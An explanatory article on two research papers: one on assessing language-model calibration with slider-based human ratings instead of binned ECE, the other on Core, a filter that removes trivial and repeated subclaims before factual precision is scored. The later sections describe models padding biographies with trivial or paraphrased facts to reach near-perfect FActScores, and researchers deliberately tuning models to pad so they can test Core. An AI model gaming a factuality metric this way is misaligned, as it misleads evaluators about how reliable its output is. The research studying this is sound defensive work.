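# Benjamin Van Durme and Zhengping Jiang on measuring calibration and factual precision

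## The researchers and the two measurements they examine

Calibration and factual precision are two measures of how far people can rely on a language model's output. Calibration concerns the probabilities that a model gives its answers. If a well-calibrated model gives a probability of 0.7 to each of a thousand answers, about 700 of them are right. Factual precision is the share of separate statements in a longer text, such as a biography, that a chosen source supports. Each measure produces a single number, which depends on how the evaluator groups predictions, for calibration, or which statements the evaluator counts, for factual precision.

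Two papers from Johns Hopkins University are about that decision. *Addressing the Binning Problem in Calibration Assessment through Scalar Annotations* (Jiang, Liu and Van Durme, 2024) proposes collecting human ratings on a continuous scale instead of category labels, so that an evaluator can check a model's probabilities without grouping them. *CORE* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proposes a filter, also called Core, that drops trivial and repeated statements before anyone computes factual precision. Its final version came out in 2025.

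Benjamin Van Durme is an associate professor of computer science at Johns Hopkins. Microsoft's *Ben Van Durme* profile also lists him as a principal researcher at the company and includes crowdsourcing among his interests. Zhengping Jiang worked on the papers as a doctoral student advised by Van Durme and Anqi Liu, an assistant professor in the same department. Schmidt Sciences' *Anqi Liu* page describes her research as machine learning that copes with changing data and gives honest estimates of its own uncertainty. In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Anqi Liu* page, she gives the lack of such estimates as one reason for caring about existential safety. The papers address narrower concerns: the calibration paper is motivated by users' trust in a model's predictions, and the Core paper by the suspicion that some gains in factuality scores don't reflect gains in factuality.

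### Calibration and the choice of bins

A single prediction can't show whether a model is calibrated. If a model gives an answer a probability of 0.7 and the answer is right, the result is also consistent with a probability of 0.5 or 0.99. Evaluators therefore pool predictions and compare the average probability with the share of answers that were right.

The usual result is the expected calibration error (ECE), which Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, computed with 15 bins. The evaluator cuts the range from 0 to 1 into $M$ intervals, or bins, and sorts the $n$ predictions into them by confidence, meaning the probability of the model's top answer. Within each bin $B_m$, the evaluator takes the gap between the average confidence and the share of correct answers. ECE is the average gap, with each bin weighted by how many predictions it holds:

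$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Suppose a model makes ten predictions at confidence 0.6 and gets nine right, then makes ten at confidence 0.9 and gets six right. The model is underconfident on the first ten and overconfident on the second ten. ECE is 0.3 if the two groups fall in separate bins, but 0 if they share a bin, because average confidence and accuracy are then both 0.75.

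| Bins | Average confidence | Share correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| One bin for all 20 | 0.75 | 15/20 = 0.75 | 0 |
| Two bins: the ten at 0.6 | 0.60 | 9/10 = 0.90 | 0.30 |
| Two bins: the ten at 0.9 | 0.90 | 6/10 = 0.60 | 0.30 |

With one bin the ECE is 0, a perfect score. With two it is 0.3. The predictions are the same.

In *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019) proved that grouping predictions into bins can only lower the measured calibration error, because errors in opposite directions cancel inside a bin. They also showed that for any set of bins, there is a case where the binned error is 0 but the true error is at least 0.49 on a scale from 0 to 1. For an ordinary image classifier tested on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, 15 bins gave an error of about 0.02, but finer bins showed that the true error was at least twice that.

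Adding more bins does not solve the problem, though, because the proof by Kumar and colleagues assumes unlimited data, and with a finite test set narrow bins can make the estimated error too high. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model's confidences all lie close to 0.7, and each bin holds one prediction. The gap between confidence and accuracy is then about 0.3 when the answer is right and 0.7 when it is wrong, which averages to 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42, even though the model's true calibration error is zero. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) found this bias in simulations based on realistic models and data, and it was worst for perfectly calibrated models. Bins with equal numbers of predictions gave better estimates in those simulations than bins of equal width, but the evaluator still has to choose how many bins to use.

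Changing the number of bins can change how models rank, not just their scores. In *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning*, Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues (2019) tested how stable the ranking of several recalibration techniques was as the number of bins changed. For evenly spaced bins, the average rank correlation was only 0.37, where 1 would mean the ranking never changed. Jiang, Liu and Van Durme found the same problem with language models trained to interpret indirect answers to yes-or-no questions. BERT-large had a slightly lower ECE than the 1.3-billion-parameter GPT-Neo with 5 bins (0.291 against 0.295) but a higher one with 100 bins (0.334 against 0.320), so an evaluator could favour either model by choosing the number of bins.

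A model can also have low calibration error without being useful. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a model that is shown pictures, half of dogs and half of cats, and gives a probability of 0.5 every time. The model is perfectly calibrated, but its answers don't help anyone tell the dogs from the cats.

### From categories to sliders

Evaluators group predictions into bins because most datasets give each item one category label, which either matches the model's answer or doesn't. If every item had its own degree of truth, an evaluator could compare the model's confidence with it directly. Van Durme had worked for years on ways to collect such degrees before the calibration paper.

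Sakaguchi and Van Durme (2018), in *Efficient Online Scalar Annotation with Bounded Support*, describe two problems with ordered categories. On a five-step scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely", the steps may not be equally far apart, and two items in the same step may still differ. Rating items from 0 to 100 avoids both problems in principle, but annotators may have no settled sense of what 60 means for a given task. Asking them which of two items ranks higher is easier, but each answer carries less information. Sakaguchi and Van Durme combine rating and comparison in a procedure named EASL (Efficient Annotation of Scalar Labels). Annotators see several items together and place each on a scale, so the other items serve as reference points. The procedure keeps a probability distribution for the value of every item, updates it with each rating, and uses the remaining uncertainty to select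 what to show next. On several of their tasks, two ratings per item gave about the quality that had previously taken three, so the same budget could pay for a dataset 50% larger. Their aim was to reach the existing consensus at lower cost, not to correct human bias.

*Uncertain Natural Language Inference* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2019), whose authors include Sakaguchi and Van Durme, applied the slider to natural language inference (NLI). In NLI, a person or a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or is neutral towards it. In uncertain natural language inference (UNLI), annotators instead estimate how likely the hypothesis is given the premise. For example, one pair in the data has the premise "A man is singing into a microphone" and the hypothesis "A man performs a song." The original category label is neutral, since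 he might only be testing the sound, but the UNLI annotators put the likelihood at 95%. When the hypothesis is instead that he is singing the national anthem at a crowded stadium, the label is still neutral, but the estimate falls to 0.6%.

Chen and colleagues used a logistic curve, $\sigma(\beta(x-5000))$, to convert each position $x$ on the 10,000-step slider to a probability. The curve gives finer control near the ends because people notice the difference between 0% and 1% far more than that between 50% and 51%. If $\beta$ were 0.001, for example, moving from step 5,000 to 6,000 would raise the probability from 0.50 to 0.73, while moving from 9,000 to 10,000 would raise it only from 0.982 to 0.993. Two or three annotators rated each pair, and the researchers averaged their ratings. The finished set covered 61,597 pairs from SNLI, a large existing NLI dataset.

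They then trained BERT, a language model of the time, to predict the ratings. Its best version reached a correlation of 0.68 with the ratings on the development set, compared with 0.70 for a new group of human raters. The model was therefore close to human performance, though people matched one another's ratings only roughly. Some of the model's errors were large. Given a race car sitting in the pits, it put the chance that the car was going fast at 0.72, while human raters put it at practically zero. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Always Tell Me The Odds*, have since trained larger models for the same task, and observe that general-purpose language models still tend to give coarse probabilities that favour common numbers.

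Researchers disagree about what the UNLI ratings mean. *No Strong Feelings One Way or Another* (2023), a critique of how NLI handles neutrality, points out that Chen and colleagues never explain where the words marking positions on the slider, such as "impossible" and "very likely", came from. It also gives examples of UNLI ratings that fit poorly with the spread of category labels annotators gave the same pairs. Jiang, Liu and Van Durme view the relation between ratings and labels more favourably. In their comparison, the ratings rise as the labels shift from contradiction through neutral to entailment. Both views can be right, since the ratings may put items in the right order even if individual values are wrong.

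### Checking a long text piece by piece

A biography has no single probability or label to evaluate. The common way to score one is decompose-then-verify, which splits the text into subclaims (short statements that can be checked on their own) and looks each one up in a source. Factual precision is the share of checked subclaims that are supported.

This two-sentence biography, written as an example, yields five subclaims: "Marie Curie was a physicist and chemist who won two Nobel Prizes. She was born in Kraków in 1867."

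- Marie Curie was a physicist.
- Marie Curie was a chemist.
- Marie Curie won two Nobel Prizes.
- Marie Curie was born in Kraków.
- Marie Curie was born in 1867.

Wikipedia supports four of the five claims, so the factual precision is 80%. The error is her birthplace, which was Warsaw, not Kraków. Scoring whole sentences as right or wrong would give 50%, and scoring the biography as a unit would count it as false.

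Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, gave this method the form that later work mostly follows. They did not invent decomposition, and they credit earlier research on summarisation and fact-checking for it. What they added was a definition for long model-written text, a large human study and an automatic version. For a response $y$ with a list of subclaims $A_y$ (they say "atomic facts") and a knowledge source $C$, the score is

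$$f(y)=\frac{1}{|A_y|}\sum_{a\in A_y}\mathbb{I}[a\text{ is supported by }C]$$

where $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 for a supported subclaim and 0 otherwise. A model's FActScore is the average of $f$ over the prompts that it doesn't decline to answer. The definition rests on the assumptions that support is never debatable, that every subclaim matters equally, and that the source does not conflict with itself or overlap. Min and colleagues chose biographies and Wikipedia because the pair meets these conditions tolerably well. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version, keeps the same two steps and the same assumptions.

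In the human study, annotators checked biographies of 183 people written by three systems of the day. InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and the search-based PerplexityAI 71.5%. Splitting the text finely mattered because 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported information. Human checking cost about $4 per biography, so the authors built an automatic estimator, which came within 2 percentage points of the human scores. They then ran it on 6,500 biographies from 13 more models.

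"Supported" is narrower than "true". One PerplexityAI biography included a claim that the actor Kang Ji-hwan had donated to charity. He may well have done so, but the annotators marked the claim as unsupported because Wikipedia didn't mention it.

The formula also doesn't measure how much a text tells its reader. Min and colleagues acknowledge that it measures precision and not recall, so a biography consisting only of "Marie Curie was a physicist" scores 100%. Because every statement has equal weight, trivial ones can also inflate the score. Adding five statements such as "Marie Curie was a person" and "Marie Curie existed" to the Curie biography raises its score from 4/5 to 9/10, even though the error about Kraków remains. Jiang and colleagues designed Core to prevent this inflation.

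### How the two papers connect

Both papers keep the final averaging mostly unchanged but change what goes into it. The calibration paper replaces right-or-wrong labels, which are informative only in aggregate, with a human rating for each item. Core uses a shorter list of subclaims instead of everything the decomposition step produced.

They also share a component. To judge how informative a subclaim is, Core needs the probability that it holds given only what is true of nearly anyone in the domain, such as that the person exists. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues get this probability from an NLI model that they trained further on the UNLI ratings. "Marie Curie was a physicist" is improbable given so little information, so it gets a high weight, while "Marie Curie was a person" gets almost none. The researchers acknowledge that Core works only as well as the models inside it, and a UNLI model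 that misjudges statements about race cars can also misjudge subclaims.

Only Core has been tested against deliberate gaming. The researchers tuned language models to write empty or repetitive biographies and checked whether the scores went up. The calibration paper deals with a problem among evaluators acting in good faith, who can rank the same models differently because one used 5 bins and another used 100.

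## Measuring calibration with human ratings on a scale

A slider rating is one number, but a classifier gives a probability for every label, so the two can't be compared directly. In the 2024 calibration paper, Jiang and colleagues reduce the classifier's probabilities to one number and compare it with the human rating for each item.

### From label probabilities to a single score

The evaluator first chooses a dimension along which the labels can be ordered. For NLI, the dimension is how likely the hypothesis is given the premise. Each label $y_i$ then gets a value $f(y_i)$ on that dimension: 0 for contradiction, 0.2 for neutral and 1 for entailment. The method doesn't suit labels without a natural order, such as the topics of news articles.

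To find people who could give consistent slider ratings, Jiang and colleagues recruited workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk with a trial task of five fairly clear items. They kept those whose ratings had a correlation above 0.6 with the combined ratings of the others. Workers who spent longer on the task, and longer reviewing their answers, tended to agree more with the others.

Even careful people may use a slider differently, so Chen and colleagues had their UNLI annotators rate five pairs side by side. *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* (2026), a more recent study with 328 participants, began with five practice items with feedback and showed a guide to dividing up the 0–100 scale. The wording at the ends of the scale also matters. *No Strong Feelings One Way or Another* notes that the top of UNLI's slider was labeled "very likely", which falls short of certainty.

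The evaluator then computes the model's expected label score, which is the average of the label values weighted by the model's probabilities $\hat p_i(x)$ for item $x$:

$$\tilde s(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{K} f(y_i)\,\hat p_i(x)$$

Suppose 50% of a large group of annotators would choose entailment for an item, 40% neutral and 10% contradiction. Their expected label score is 0.5 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.58. A model that gives the same labels probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 scores 0.74, so it is off by 0.16. In practice the evaluator doesn't know the annotators' shares, so the method relies on the average of two or three people's slider ratings being close to 0.58.

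Two measures summarise the gaps over a whole dataset. Mean absolute error is the average distance between the model's scores and the ratings. Ranking risk is the chance that the model puts a random pair of items in a different order from the ratings. If three items have ratings of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.7 and the model scores them 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9, the mean absolute error is 0.2 but the ranking risk is zero, because a constant shift does not change the order.

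Mean absolute error is the better choice when the ratings and the label values share a scale, since it detects a model that is consistently too confident. Ranking risk is safer when annotators agree about the order of items but not about what 60% means. The evaluator must still choose $f$, because it can change the ranking. An all-neutral item ranks below one split 30/70 between entailment and contradiction if neutral is worth 0.2, but above it if neutral is worth 0.5.

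### What a gap in scores implies about calibration

The quantity that the evaluator would like to know is the class-wise calibration error, the average gap per item and per class between the model's probability and the true label probability. With two labels worth 0 and 1, Jiang and colleagues show that mean absolute error equals it exactly. With $K$ labels, the lowest worth 0 and the highest worth $f_{\max}$, mean absolute error gives a lower limit instead:

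$$\text{mean absolute error}\;\le\;\frac{K f_{\max}}{2}\times\text{class-wise calibration error}$$

The bound holds because probabilities sum to 1, so any probability a model adds to some labels must come from others. The total moved is half the sum of the absolute per-label gaps, and each unit moved can change the score by at most $f_{\max}$. In the example, $K f_{\max}/2$ is 1.5, so a score gap of 0.16 implies a class-wise error of at least 0.16/1.5 = 0.107. The actual error is (0.2 + 0.2 + 0)/3 = 0.133. The bound is lower because the model moved 0.2 from neutral to entailment, a distance of 0.8 on the scale rather than the full 1.

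A model can have a small gap in scores and still be poorly calibrated. If all annotators call an item neutral, its score is 0.2. A model that assigns probabilities of 0.2 to entailment, 0 to neutral and 0.8 to contradiction also gives the item a score of 0.2. Its mean absolute error on that item is zero, but its class-wise error is 0.667, the largest possible with three labels.

Real items can produce a milder version of this. In ChaosNLI, a dataset with 100 labels per item, one premise describes an elderly woman crafting a design on a loom, and the hypothesis is that she is sewing. The annotators split 35/31/34 between entailment, neutral and contradiction, which gives a score of 0.412. A model that put 26.5% on entailment and 73.5% on neutral would get the same score, even though it gave no probability to contradiction, the label 34 annotators chose.

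The theorem for ranking is similar. A model's ranking risk can exceed the lowest achievable risk by at most a multiple of its class-wise error, so if a model ranks items much worse than the best ranking would, its probabilities must be wrong. This multiple grows much faster with the number of labels than the one for mean absolute error, so the bound is weaker.

The ranking theorem also assumes that if one item favours entailment over neutral more strongly than another item does, it also favours neutral over contradiction more strongly. Jiang and colleagues consider this reasonable for ChaosNLI, where probability shifts gradually from contradiction through neutral to entailment. That may be right for the typical item, but the loom item breaks the assumption when compared with one split 20/70/10. The loom item favours entailment over neutral more strongly, but neutral over contradiction less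 strongly. Jiang and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with two films rated from 1 to 5. The first has an average of 3.2 and a most common rating of 2, and the second has an average of 3.1 and a most common rating of 5. Which film ranks higher depends on whether one uses the average or the most common rating.

### Experiments on three datasets

ChaosNLI offers the most direct test, since its 100 labels per item give a fair estimate of the true label distribution. Jiang and colleagues collected two or three UNLI-style ratings for each of the same items and evaluated several models with both the ratings and the labels. Mean absolute error and ranking risk put the models in the same order as the class-wise error computed from the 100 labels, but the lower limit derived from ranking swapped the top two. On this evidence, a few ratings per item can replace 100 labels for choosing between models.

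They also trained RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, on the ordinary SNLI labels, either alone or together with UNLI ratings. One version of the joint training penalised predictions for their distance from the ratings, and the other penalised pairs ranked in the wrong order. Every rated item was already in the SNLI training set, so any gain had to come from the ratings and not from extra text.

| Model and training | Accuracy (%) | Class-wise error (%) | Mean absolute error (%) | Ranking risk (%) |
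|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-base, labels only | 91.6 | 18.3 | 24.2 | 24.2 |
| RoBERTa-base, plus rating distance | 91.8 | 17.4 | 23.6 | 23.9 |
| RoBERTa-base, plus rating order | 91.8 | 17.9 | 23.8 | 23.9 |
| RoBERTa-large, labels only | 92.7 | 16.1 | 23.6 | 23.0 |
| RoBERTa-large, plus rating distance | 92.9 | 15.0 | 22.7 | 22.6 |
| RoBERTa-large, plus rating order | 93.2 | 15.6 | 23.0 | 22.7 |

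The gains are small but consistent. The class-wise error is the most reliable column here because it uses ChaosNLI's category labels. A model trained on slider ratings might do better on the last two columns just by learning how people use the slider.

The table also shows a slight mismatch between ratings and labels. If each rating equalled the annotators' expected label score, a mean absolute error of 22.7% would imply a class-wise error of at least 15.1%, but the measured value is 15.0%. Even this tiny violation of the bound means that the ratings don't exactly match the expected label scores. This is unsurprising, given that neutral is always scored 0.2. A model that correctly called both of the earlier pairs about the singer neutral would score 0.2 on each, far from the ratings at either extreme.

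Two further studies tested whether sliders work outside NLI. One used WiCE, a dataset of Wikipedia claims paired with the sources the articles cite, in which the original annotators marked each claim as supported, partially supported or not supported. Jiang and colleagues instead had three qualified workers rate each of 200 claims on a slider, which took no more annotations per claim than the original labels had. Ratings were higher for claims in the more supported categories. They also distinguished between claims within the same category, especially the partially supported one, where the source may back almost all of a claim's content or almost none.

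Circa, the other dataset, contains indirect answers to yes-or-no questions. Its labels are already fine-grained ("probably yes", "in the middle"), so a slider adds less detail. Three workers rated each of 300 answers, and could see their own earlier ratings just above and below the current one as they worked. The ratings still distinguished answers with the same label. For example, two answers were originally labelled "probably yes". "The crime rate is low", in reply to a question about whether a neighbourhood has a good reputation, got 0.8. An answer that mentioned "some crossover", in reply to a question about sharing one's parents' taste in music, got 0.6.

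The researchers then used the 300 ratings to evaluate four models trained on the rest of Circa. They gave the five main labels evenly spaced values from 0 to 1.

| Measure (lower is better) | BERT-base | BERT-large | GPT-Neo 1.3B | GPT-Neo 2.7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECE, 5 bins | 0.280 | 0.291 | 0.295 | 0.267 |
| ECE, 100 bins | 0.312 | 0.334 | 0.320 | 0.293 |
| Mean absolute error | 0.183 | 0.179 | 0.167 | 0.155 |
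| Ranking risk | 0.245 | 0.230 | 0.228 | 0.214 |

Both rating-based measures rank the models by size, but ECE doesn't with either number of bins. Jiang and colleagues count this in the method's favour because earlier research had found larger models to be better calibrated. But Circa has no set of 100 labels to confirm that this holds for these four models, so their argument depends on assuming that the ranking by size is correct.

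Another explanation for the size ordering is that larger models may simply be more accurate, since a rating-based measure rewards accuracy as well as calibration. The model that gives every dog or cat picture a probability of 0.5 has an ECE of zero, but its mean absolute error is 0.5 when compared with ratings of 1 for each dog and 0 for each cat. Mean absolute error is more useful for many purposes, but it measures something different from ECE, so a disagreement between the two doesn't prove that ECE is wrong.

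All of these models are old and small by current standards. The largest has 2.7 billion parameters, and none is a general-purpose assistant that states its confidence in words. It is an open question whether rating-based measures would rank such systems sensibly.

### One person's doubt and many people's disagreement

Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022), in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, also want to evaluate models item by item, but against a different target. They consider a model calibrated if it gives each label the probability that a randomly chosen person would pick it. They measured the ECE of an oracle that meets this definition perfectly, because it reports each label's exact share of an item's 100 ChaosNLI annotations. The oracle's top answer always matches the majority, so its accuracy is 1, but its confidence is lower wherever people disagree, which ECE treats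 as underconfidence. The oracle's ECE was 0.25, compared with 0.14 for an ordinary RoBERTa.

The same study shows how lowering ECE can leave the underlying problem in place. Temperature scaling, a standard correction, divides a model's raw scores by a constant so that its probabilities become less extreme. It cut RoBERTa's ECE from 0.14 to 0.03. The average distance between the model's probabilities and the annotators' shares, which is half the sum of the absolute gaps, fell only from 0.26 to 0.22. (A distance of 0.26 over three labels is a class-wise error of 0.17, which agrees well with the table of RoBERTa results above.)

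A slider measures how likely one person thinks the hypothesis is. *Interpreting Predictive Probabilities* (Baan, Fernández and colleagues, 2024) accordingly lists UNLI as a source of individual confidence scores, separate from datasets that collect many labels per item. The distinction matters most for the method's main selling point, its low cost, because the savings depend on individuals being unsure when the group is divided. Suppose half of all people are sure that a hypothesis is true and the other half are sure that it is false. The average over everyone is 0.5, but the average of three random people can only be 0, 0.33, 0.67 or 1, and it misses 0.5 by 0.25 on average. With 100 people the typical miss is about 0.04. If instead everyone is unsure and sets the slider to 0.5, three people are enough.

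For *In the Eye of the Beholder*, Riedler, Orth and colleagues (2026) had five people label each of 225 SNLI items and rate their confidence from 1 to 6. Average confidence was 5.39 when all five agreed and 4.67 when they split three to two. Because confidence fell only slightly with disagreement, Riedler and colleagues conclude that people can hold competing readings confidently. This is only indirect evidence about slider ratings, since someone can be quite sure that "neutral" is the right label while putting the likelihood at 30%.

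Keeping only annotators whose ratings correlate with everyone else's removes careless people, but it may also remove people with a consistent minority reading. Even with many labels, a single distribution for "people" is a simplification, as Baan and colleagues concede in the 2022 paper, because the annotators may belong to groups that differ from one another and the combined shares may represent none of them.

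The dispute may matter less than it seems for ranking models, because the orderings on ChaosNLI agreed whichever kind of human data the evaluator used. But a couple of slider ratings are a weak basis for judging whether a model's 70% on a particular item reflects how people would divide.

### Getting by with one label, and predicting the ratings

*Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (Tao, Luo and colleagues, 2026) offers an alternative to sliders for reducing labeling costs. It studies how to correct a model's probabilities when annotators disagree. The usual practice is to fit the correction to majority labels, which can make the probabilities less accurate. In a constructed example where annotators split 70/30 on one group of items, temperature scaling reduced the ECE measured with majority labels from 3.25% to 1.11% but raised the error against the actual label shares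 from 6.26% to 9.64%.

Their remedy is to fit the correction to one label per item, drawn at random from the annotators' labels, instead of the majority label. Across roughly 1,550 ChaosNLI items, the random labels reflect the annotators' disagreement in about the right proportions, which is enough to set a single temperature. For RoBERTa-large, the error measured against sampled human labels was 10.6% after fitting to majority labels, 2.8% after fitting to one random label per item, and 3.2% after fitting to the full distributions. In all eight combinations of dataset and model they tried, the error after fitting to one random label per item was within 0.6 percentage points of the error after fitting to the full distributions.

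This makes a strong case for using cheap labels to repair a model's overall confidence, but they don't replace ratings for evaluation. Tao and colleagues still used the full label sets to measure their results, and most of their headline figures use 15 bins. A single random label also contains almost no information about whether its item is ambiguous.

The Johns Hopkins group has moved from using ratings for evaluation to predicting them. Wang and colleagues divide the range from 0 to 1 into as many as 100 bins, add a special token for each bin to a language model's vocabulary, and train the model to express its answer as a probability distribution over these tokens. The final estimate is the expected label score, with a value from each bin, such as its midpoint, replacing $f$.

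For training targets, they adapt a rule from the 2024 paper that converts a rating back into a label distribution. The rule places a bell curve around the rating and cuts it halfway between neighbouring label values. With the NLI values, the cuts fall at 0.1 and 0.6, so a rating of 0.58 with a standard deviation of 0.1 becomes about 42% entailment, 58% neutral and practically no contradiction. The annotators in the earlier example, which also scored 0.58, had split 50% entailment, 40% neutral and 10% contradiction, so the conversion loses the 10% who chose contradiction.

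Human ratings were limited, so Wang and colleagues had four open models estimate probabilities for other NLI items and used another model to judge the reasoning where the estimates diverged. They also trained on pairs in which one item is known to be more likely. Their 14-billion-parameter model reached a rank correlation of 0.81 with the UNLI ratings, compared with 0.73 for people. On the Circa ratings, a version trained on UNLI alone scored 0.54, and adding the extra data and ranking pairs raised that to 0.75.

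Their ChaosNLI results are relevant to the dispute about disagreement. On the 1,514 items from SNLI, the model's estimates had a rank correlation of 0.90 with scores computed from each item's 100 labels. A model trained largely to imitate slider ratings can therefore rank items in nearly the same order as a crowd's votes. On the 1,599 items from MNLI, a more varied dataset, the correlation was 0.80. Oddly, the paper reports the same ranking risk, 0.196, for both sets.

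A training loss based only on the expected label score has the same weakness as the score itself. If the correct rating is 0.5, a model that puts half its probability on 0 and half on 1 has the right average and incurs no penalty. Wang and colleagues point out that the 2024 ranking theory assumes predictions with a single peak, which their models don't always produce, so on human ratings they train the model to match the whole bell curve. Multiple peaks aren't always a mistake, though. In examples they show from an earlier study of annotator disagreement, the model's predictions had several peaks where people's ratings did too.

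## Scoring factual precision without credit for trivial or repeated claims

A model can inflate its factual precision by adding trivial statements or by paraphrasing one safe fact. In an example from Jiang and colleagues, a biography of Joe Biden that repeats "Biden is a human" ten times scores 100%. In another of their examples, an ordinary biography of the French footballer Adil Rami got a FActScore of 81.5%, while a response to a prompt asking for obvious facts about him, repeated in different words, got 100%.

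Decomposition usually proceeds sentence by sentence, so it does not detect claims repeated in different sentences. Core runs between decomposition and verification, where it can compare all the subclaims in a text. It accepts subclaims from any decomposition method.

### How Core selects subclaims

The procedure has six steps.

1. Split the text into subclaims, using the base metric's own method.
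2. Use an NLI model to test whether each subclaim follows from the sentence it came from.
3. Test every pair of subclaims, in both directions, to see whether one follows from the other.
4. Give each subclaim a weight for how informative it is.
5. Find the set of subclaims with the highest total weight that meets two constraints.
6. Verify only that set, and compute factual precision from it.

Step 3 takes 33 × 32 = 1,056 tests for a biography with 33 subclaims, but Jiang and colleagues describe the added overhead as minimal because the extra operations can run in parallel.

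Step 5 is an integer program, an optimisation problem whose variables must be whole numbers. Here $x_i$ is 1 if Core keeps subclaim $s_i$ and 0 if it drops it, and $w_i$ is the subclaim's weight:

$$\text{maximise }\sum_i w_i x_i\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_i p_i x_i\le 0\quad\text{and}\quad x_i+x_j\le 1\ \text{ if } s_i \text{ entails } s_j \text{ or } s_j \text{ entails } s_i$$

The first constraint limits subclaims that the decomposition step invented or distorted. The evaluator chooses $p$, the minimum share of kept subclaims that must follow from their source sentences. The value of $p_i$ is $p-1$ for a faithful subclaim and $p$ for an unfaithful one. With $p=0.8$, each faithful subclaim adds −0.2 to the sum and each unfaithful one 0.8, so four faithful subclaims offset one unfaithful one. Setting $p=1$ would exclude all unfaithful subclaims, but a single mistake by the NLI model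 would then remove a good subclaim.

Under the second constraint, Core can't keep two subclaims if either follows from the other, so ten paraphrases of "Biden is a human" count once. Decomposition may also produce both "Michael Collins piloted Apollo 11's command module in 1969" and the vaguer "Michael Collins was a pilot", and Core keeps only one of them. The weights matter here because with equal weights Core could keep either one.

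### Weighting subclaims by how surprising they are

Jiang and colleagues use the term "bleached claims" for the statements true of nearly anyone in the domain. For biographies they list nine, including that the person exists, breathes, is famous and has some abilities. If $P(c\mid h)$ is the UNLI model's probability for a subclaim $c$ given a bleached claim $h$, the weight is

$$w(c)=\min_{h}\bigl(-\log P(c\mid h)\bigr)$$

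Taking the minimum means that a subclaim gets a low weight if any one bleached claim makes it likely. With natural logarithms, a subclaim with probability 0.99 has a weight of 0.01, and one with probability 0.001 has a weight of 6.91.

Even a weight of 0.01 adds to the total, so Core would still keep the trivial subclaim. To prevent this, the researchers subtract a small number $\epsilon$ from every weight. If $\epsilon$ is 0.02, the trivial subclaim's weight becomes −0.01, so keeping it lowers the total. The informative subclaim still has a weight of 6.89.

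This leaves a small loophole, because a trivial but faithful subclaim can help satisfy the first constraint. Suppose $p=0.8$ and a text has three informative faithful subclaims, one trivial faithful one and one unfaithful one with a weight of 6.89. Three faithful subclaims aren't enough to admit the unfaithful one, but four are, so keeping the trivial subclaim improves the program's objective value. Setting $p=1$ closes the loophole.

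As a further safeguard, the researchers cap the weights using an ordinary NLI model. If that model finds that a bleached claim entails the subclaim, the weight should drop to zero before the subtraction, whatever the UNLI model estimated. However, the formula in the appendix of both the preprint and the final version appears to be reversed:

$$\tilde w(c)=\min\bigl(w(c),\,-\log(1-I)\bigr)-\epsilon$$

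Here $I$ is 1 if some bleached claim entails $c$, and 0 otherwise. For a trivial subclaim, $-\log(1-1)$ is infinite, so the cap has no effect. For an informative one, $-\log(1-0)$ is zero, so its weight falls to $-\epsilon$ and Core drops it. Replacing $1-I$ with $I$ gives the behaviour that the text describes. The printed formula is probably a misprint rather than a software error, since a program that discarded informative subclaims would be unlikely to leave the scores of ordinary biographies almost unchanged.

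Core uses the weights only to choose which subclaims to keep, and each kept subclaim counts equally towards the score, however important it is. *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (2025) instead weights subclaims by their importance to the user's question. On questions with a single answer, its precision score was 72.8% for normal responses and 48.7% for responses with the key information wrong, and FActScore was less sensitive to such errors. Core's weights would be a poor substitute for importance, because an obscure detail can be very improbable and still not matter to anyone.

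### Two worked examples

One example in the Core paper is a short text that describes Adil Rami as a professional football player, a center-forward and part of a football squad. Decomposition produces nine subclaims, three of which are "Adil Rami is a football player". The source supports eight of the nine (89%), all except "center-forward", since Rami is a defender. Core keeps four subclaims: that he is a professional, a football player, a center-forward and a member of a football squad. The source supports three of these, so the score falls to 75%.

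The result depends on what the NLI model counts as entailment. A stricter model might treat being a center-forward as entailing being a football player and a member of a squad. Core would then keep "center-forward" and one claim that he is a professional, for a score of 50%.

In the other example, a model that doesn't know how a coin landed guesses that it landed both heads and tails. Decomposition produces the combined claim and its two halves. The combined claim entails each half, so Core can keep either the combined claim or the two halves. With equal weights, it keeps the halves, one of which is right, and the score is 50%. With informativeness weights, each half has a weight of 0.69 because its probability is about 0.5, and the two total 1.39. If the UNLI model gives the combined claim a probability of 0.001, that claim's weight is 6.91, so Core keeps it. The combined claim is false,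 so the score is 0.

In general, Core selects a combined claim over its two parts when the combined claim's probability is lower than the product of the parts' probabilities, as with incompatible answers. Being a physicist and being a chemist tend to go together, so Core would usually keep those as separate claims and still give partial credit.

### Experiments with padded text

To test Core, Jiang and colleagues collected the names of 1,024 people from Wikidata, drawn evenly from 16 groups based on how well known they were and where they came from, and set aside 112 for testing. To get models that would pad their answers, they wrote one uninformative and one repetitive summary by hand for five people, then used these as examples to prompt Mistral-7B, a small open model, for many more. They tuned Mistral-7B and the older GPT-2 on the generated summaries so that both models padded even when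 given an ordinary request for a biography.

The researchers applied Core to several base metrics. *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (Wanner, Ebner and colleagues, 2024) introduced R-ND, a finer decomposition method. SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator) uses FActScore's decomposition prompt with some extra processing, and checks subclaims against web search results instead of Wikipedia passages. VeriScore extracts only verifiable claims. The table gives the scores of Mistral's texts before and after adding Core.

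| Texts and base metric | Ordinary (%) | Uninformative (%) | Repetitive (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
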